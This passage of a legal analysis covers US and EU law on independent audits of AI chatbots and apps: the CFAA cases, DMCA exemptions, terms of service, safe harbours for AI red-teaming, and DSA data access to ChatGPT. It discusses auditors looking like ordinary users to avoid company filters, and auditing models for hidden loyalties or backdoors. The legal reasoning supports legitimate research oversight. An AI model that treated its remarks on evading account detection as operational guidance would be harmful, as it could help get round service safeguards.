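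The court ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not enough for a crime under the CFAA. Terms are long, change often and mostly go unread, so they give people poor warning of what could be a crime. The court also worried that each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction". In its view, a person violates this law only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password check on whether the user may enter. The researchers would use passwords from accounts they had created and pay wherever a site charged, so they would not be bypassing such a gate.

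The 2020 Sandvig decision concerns criminal liability under one law, and the court noted that breaking a platform's terms of service may have civil consequences. It dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitution protects research that breaks those terms, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. Auditors sometimes overstate what the case allows. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X after the 2024 US election. They write in a footnote that a 2018 decision in the case "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes", but that decision only let part of the case continue. They also consulted a law clinic, which is better protection than relying on the 2018 decision.

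One of the researchers had previously used borrowed business information to get into a recruitment site. The court also did not decide whether that was legal, because he no longer planned to do it. An auditor who borrows somebody's identity document to pass a chatbot's age check would be in a similar or worse legal position.

The court also declined to decide what happens after a company sends a cease-and-desist letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had explicitly withdrawn permission. *Sandvig* may no longer protect an auditor who gets such a letter or finds her accounts blocked.

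Companies can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to show a loss, usually of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court noted that the law's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A few hundred questions to a chatbot would hardly cause such harm, and bad publicity from an audit is a different kind of harm. But companies sometimes count the money they spent investigating the access toward this loss.

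### What the Justice Department has promised

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section (Marañon, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*, 2022). The policy separately limits prosecutions based on terms-of-service violations, according to the law firm WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022).

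An auditor looking for a backdoor in an e-mail tool is clearly investigating a security flaw. A chatbot's undisclosed preference for a sponsor's headphones is much less clearly one. A hidden loyalty probably falls between the two, since someone could use it to make an agent act against its user. For audits of an assistant's advice, the limit on terms-of-service prosecutions is therefore probably more useful than the promise about security research.

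A policy is also weaker than a law, because the department can change it and it doesn't bind private companies or state prosecutors. In *Sandvig*, the government cited earlier guidance that discouraged such prosecutions. This did not satisfy the court, partly because the head of the computer crime section had testified that a prosecution was not "impossible".

EU law is more explicit about terms of service. The preamble to the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems states that breaching them should not by itself lead to criminal liability. However, national laws differ, and bypassing a security measure can be a crime even when done with good intentions.

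### Taking software apart

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so an analyst who decrypts a robot's firmware may break this rule even if she owns the robot. Reading an unprotected package such as postmark-mcp does not break it, because there is no access control to bypass. Certificate pinning is harder to classify because it protects a connection between an app and a server, and it isn't obvious that this controls access to a copyrighted work.

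The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024, the Librarian renewed the exemption for good-faith security research. It covers programs on devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired and on computers whose owners agree. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the devices or their users safer. The exemption is no defence against claims under other laws.

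As with the Justice Department's policy, the outcome depends on what counts as a security flaw. The hospital monitor with a fixed internet address clearly has one. An app that sends data to an advertising company over a properly encrypted connection may have no flaw in this sense, although its users might object just as strongly.

Section 1201 also has a permanent exception for programs that collect personal information about someone's online activities without conspicuous notice or a way to refuse. A person may bypass a lock to identify and disable the collection, but the bypass must have no other effect on access to the work, and its only purpose must be to prevent the collection. The exception suits a user who wants to stop her television from sending data about her, but it may not cover a researcher who wants to leave the data flowing, measure it and publish the results.

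In the same 2024 review, the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research on bias and trustworthiness in generative AI. Supporters argued that fear of section 1201 was discouraging this research, and the Justice Department's computer crime section backed them. The Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts, mostly came from AI companies' control over their own services. An exemption from section 1201 would not have removed those obstacles.

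The refusal to grant an exemption is less damaging to chatbot audits than it sounds. Section 1201 doesn't stop an auditor from asking ChatGPT questions if the main obstacle is that OpenAI can close the auditor's account. The lack of an exemption matters more to someone who wants to get past the encryption on a model stored on a device to study bias rather than security. The current exemptions last until October 2027, when the next set is due. To win an exemption in that review, supporters would need better examples of research that a technical lock prevented.

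The EU's Software Directive gives lawful users a right to observe, study and test how a program works while they run it normally. A contract can't take this right away. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a licence holder may do this even for a purpose the licence doesn't cover. An auditor who lawfully obtains an app therefore has a strong legal basis for running it and watching what it does.

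Decompiling the app, or turning its machine code back into something a person can read, is more restricted. The directive allows it when it is indispensable for making another program work with the app. The analyst may not use the information for other purposes, which seems to rule out a public report on trackers. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the Court also let a lawful purchaser decompile a program to correct errors, within any limits set by the contract. It is uncertain whether a hidden data transfer counts as an error if the developer intended it.

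None of these rights covers the company's server. In 2024, a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a software company's program and used it to open a database of customer records. He had been trying to solve a problem for a client, and he reported the flaw. CISA's approach to the hospital monitor was safer because the agency gave its own machine the suspicious address on a closed network.

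### Terms of service

For most chatbot audits, the contract is a more immediate problem than criminal law. The table shows what three companies prohibited in the consumer terms they published in 2025.

| Company | Reverse engineering | Automated collection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibited, including attempts to discover the underlying components of models | Prohibits automatically extracting data or answers |
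| Anthropic | Prohibited | Prohibits scraping, and access by bots or scripts except through an API key or with permission |
| Google | Prohibited when the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information | Prohibits automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions |

All three companies make an exception for reverse engineering that the law protects, so the EU right to observe and test a program still applies. OpenAI also requires accurate information at registration, which rules out accounts under invented identities.

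These terms give auditors a reason to use the API, where automated questions are normal. But the API's answers can differ from the website's, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this matters especially for legal evidence, because consumers don't usually get shopping advice through an API. Auditors who use the API to comply with the contract may therefore miss the behaviour they want to measure.

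Breaching terms of service can be expensive for a business. The data company hiQ twice persuaded a federal appeals court to let it keep collecting public LinkedIn profiles despite the CFAA, but LinkedIn then won on its contract claim and obtained a $500,000 judgment against hiQ in 2022. A university team that sells nothing is a less likely target, and a company would find it harder to prove damages from the team's questions.

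The contract may not apply to an auditor who collects data while logged out. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid a company from collecting public data while logged out. The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it doesn't automatically cover ChatGPT. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their questions by script from logged-out browsers, so they can at least argue that they never accepted OpenAI's terms.

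Companies rarely need to go to court to stop an outside audit. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers installed to copy the adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to Facebook research tools they used for other work.

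Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, but the letter did not restore the researchers' accounts.

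### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a commitment not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects these researchers from losing their accounts. A company could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, and give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

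Criminals could also call themselves researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well because it protects only people who followed the rules, and a company could still sue anyone else. The technical promise is more difficult because a company's filters detect a stream of alarming prompts long before anyone can check what the sender does with the answers. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would also warn the company that an audit is coming. Researchers who want to know whether ordinary users get biased advice may prefer to look like ordinary users.

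Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended the safe harbour in its security policy to academic research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms. The promise covers only that company's systems, so an auditor who traces a prompt from a chatbot to a search provider would need both companies' promises.

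These commitments grew out of security research, where researcher and company usually both want the flaw fixed. But a company suspected of secretly favouring its advertisers would have a strong motive to argue that the audit was outside the safe harbour, so precise wording matters more here than for an ordinary software bug.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

EU law will soon give researchers a claim to some of OpenAI's data, even if OpenAI doesn't want to share it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on very large online search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this category on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Law firm Pinsent Masons'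 *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under these rules. ChatGPT's designation doesn't give anyone any rights over Claude.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function's 159.1 million users, but that many ChatGPT answers involve no web search. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify as one. If ChatGPT recommended a sponsor's product without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the recommendation was not part of its search engine. An auditor could reply that users see both kinds of answer in the same window.

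The DSA opens three routes to information.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface |
| Non-public data | Researchers at a research organisation, after approval by a regulator | Data that is necessary and proportionate for their project |
| Yearly audit | An independent auditing organisation that the company selects and pays | Data, staff and systems needed to check compliance |

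Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, governs the first two routes. Under both, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these include harm to privacy, consumer protection and elections, so studies of undisclosed data flows, paid advice or political favouritism could qualify. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that researchers outside Europe can in principle apply too, if they study risks within the EU.

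The public route suits social networks better than chatbots because a Reddit post already exists when a researcher asks for it, while ChatGPT writes an answer only when someone sends a question. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the law as covering whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface, which might include conversations that users have shared publicly. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether the law also entitles a researcher to send 10,000 questions by script.

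In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. One of its objections was that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves. OpenAI's ban on automated extraction could face the same objection once the new duties apply, at least for data that counts as public.

Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. For ChatGPT, the coordinator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base, makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the coordinator sends the request to the company on the researchers' behalf. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

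Getting the data can be slow. The coordinator normally has 80 working days to send the request or explain why it can't. If a team applied in early January 2027, OpenAI might not receive the request until the end of April. OpenAI would then have 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it did, it would have to suggest another way to provide suitable data. The coordinator makes the final decision, and may require the researchers to work in a secure environment, where they can analyse the data without taking a copy.

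According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a company's commercial interests should normally affect how researchers get access, and don't automatically justify refusing it. Trade secrets are therefore a weaker reason for withholding information here than in the redactions that METR accepted at Anthropic. Researchers can also request data that isn't in the catalogue the company publishes.

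The most valuable data for testing OpenAI's promise about adverts might be the results of the company's own experiments. If OpenAI has compared users with and without adverts, an auditor could use those results to test the promise much more precisely than with a few hundred test accounts. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate a similar subject, whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

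OpenAI must also publish a searchable archive of its adverts, which will show who paid for each one and when it ran. An auditor could then check whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often while that company's adverts are running. The archive won't include a payment for a better place in the answer if OpenAI doesn't treat that payment as advertising.

Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. The Commission and the Irish coordinator can demand data to check whether OpenAI complies with the DSA. They can also require it to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. They could, for example, ask for every system prompt that mentions an advertiser. The right to demand an answer may be more useful than any technical tool, as in the Korean investigation of DeepSeek.

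### What the yearly audit adds

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), very large services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Prighter, *Article 37 Independent audit*). The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has joined. The company must give them full access to data, staff and systems, according to EUR-Lex's official summary of the auditing rules, *Digital Services Act*. On paper, this is wider than the access OpenAI has agreed with its embedded assessors, not all of whom can speak freely to employees.

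However, the audit's scope is narrower, so an auditor might conclude that OpenAI properly assessed the risk of biased product advice without testing thousands of recommendations herself. The company also chooses the auditor, subject to rules on independence and expertise. Very few auditing firms have experience looking for hidden behaviour in a model, and the low success rates in AuditBench suggest that a good result from one of them would be weak evidence that the model has none.

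The first audit of ChatGPT is due by about the beginning of 2028. The obligation starts four months after designation, and the auditors then have a year to finish. OpenAI must publish the report within three months of completion.

Individual users have a separate right under the GDPR to ask a company for their own data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they can normally insist on the names of the organisations that received it, not just categories such as "advertising partners". A request could therefore expose server-side forwarding that no browser recording shows. The right applies to any company within the GDPR's reach, including Anthropic and xAI, and the auditor needs nobody's approval. However, a request works only for a real person's data, and only if the company answers truthfully.

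### A university team with its own accounts

Suppose a team at a Dutch university, working with colleagues in the United States, wants to know whether ChatGPT favours its advertisers and where it sends users' prompts. The team opens test accounts, sends several hundred questions by script, records the traffic and examines the Android app. The table gives the likely legal position for each step.

| Step | United States | European Union |
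|---|---|---|
| Record traffic from the team's own devices and accounts | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed, with data protection duties if real people appear |
| Open accounts under invented names | Probably no federal crime; breaks OpenAI's terms | A breach of terms alone should not be a crime; breaks OpenAI's terms |
| Send questions to the website by script | The same | The same; uncertain whether the DSA will override the terms |
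| Send the questions through the API | Allowed within the API's terms | Allowed within the API's terms |
| Run the app and observe what it does | Allowed if the team bypasses no lock | Settled: allowed, whatever the contract states |
| Decompile the app to look for trackers | Uncertain if this bypasses a lock or breaks the terms | Uncertain unless needed for interoperability or to correct errors |
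| Use someone else's login, or a password found in the app | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Request OpenAI's non-public data | No general right | Possible from January 2027, with a regulator's approval |

The team can reduce its risk by using the API for everything except the comparison with the website, and by asking the website only as many questions as the statistics require. The Dutch members could run the app while their American colleagues analyse the results. An ethics board's approval and a lawyer's advice would help show good faith, but would not stop OpenAI from closing the accounts.

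If OpenAI closes the team's accounts or withdraws its permission in writing, the position under American law in the second and third rows changes. Continuing with new accounts might then be unauthorised access under the reasoning in *Power Ventures*, and no court has decided how that reasoning applies to academic audits after *Van Buren*. The team would do better to stop, publish what it has, and apply to the Irish coordinator for the rest of the data.
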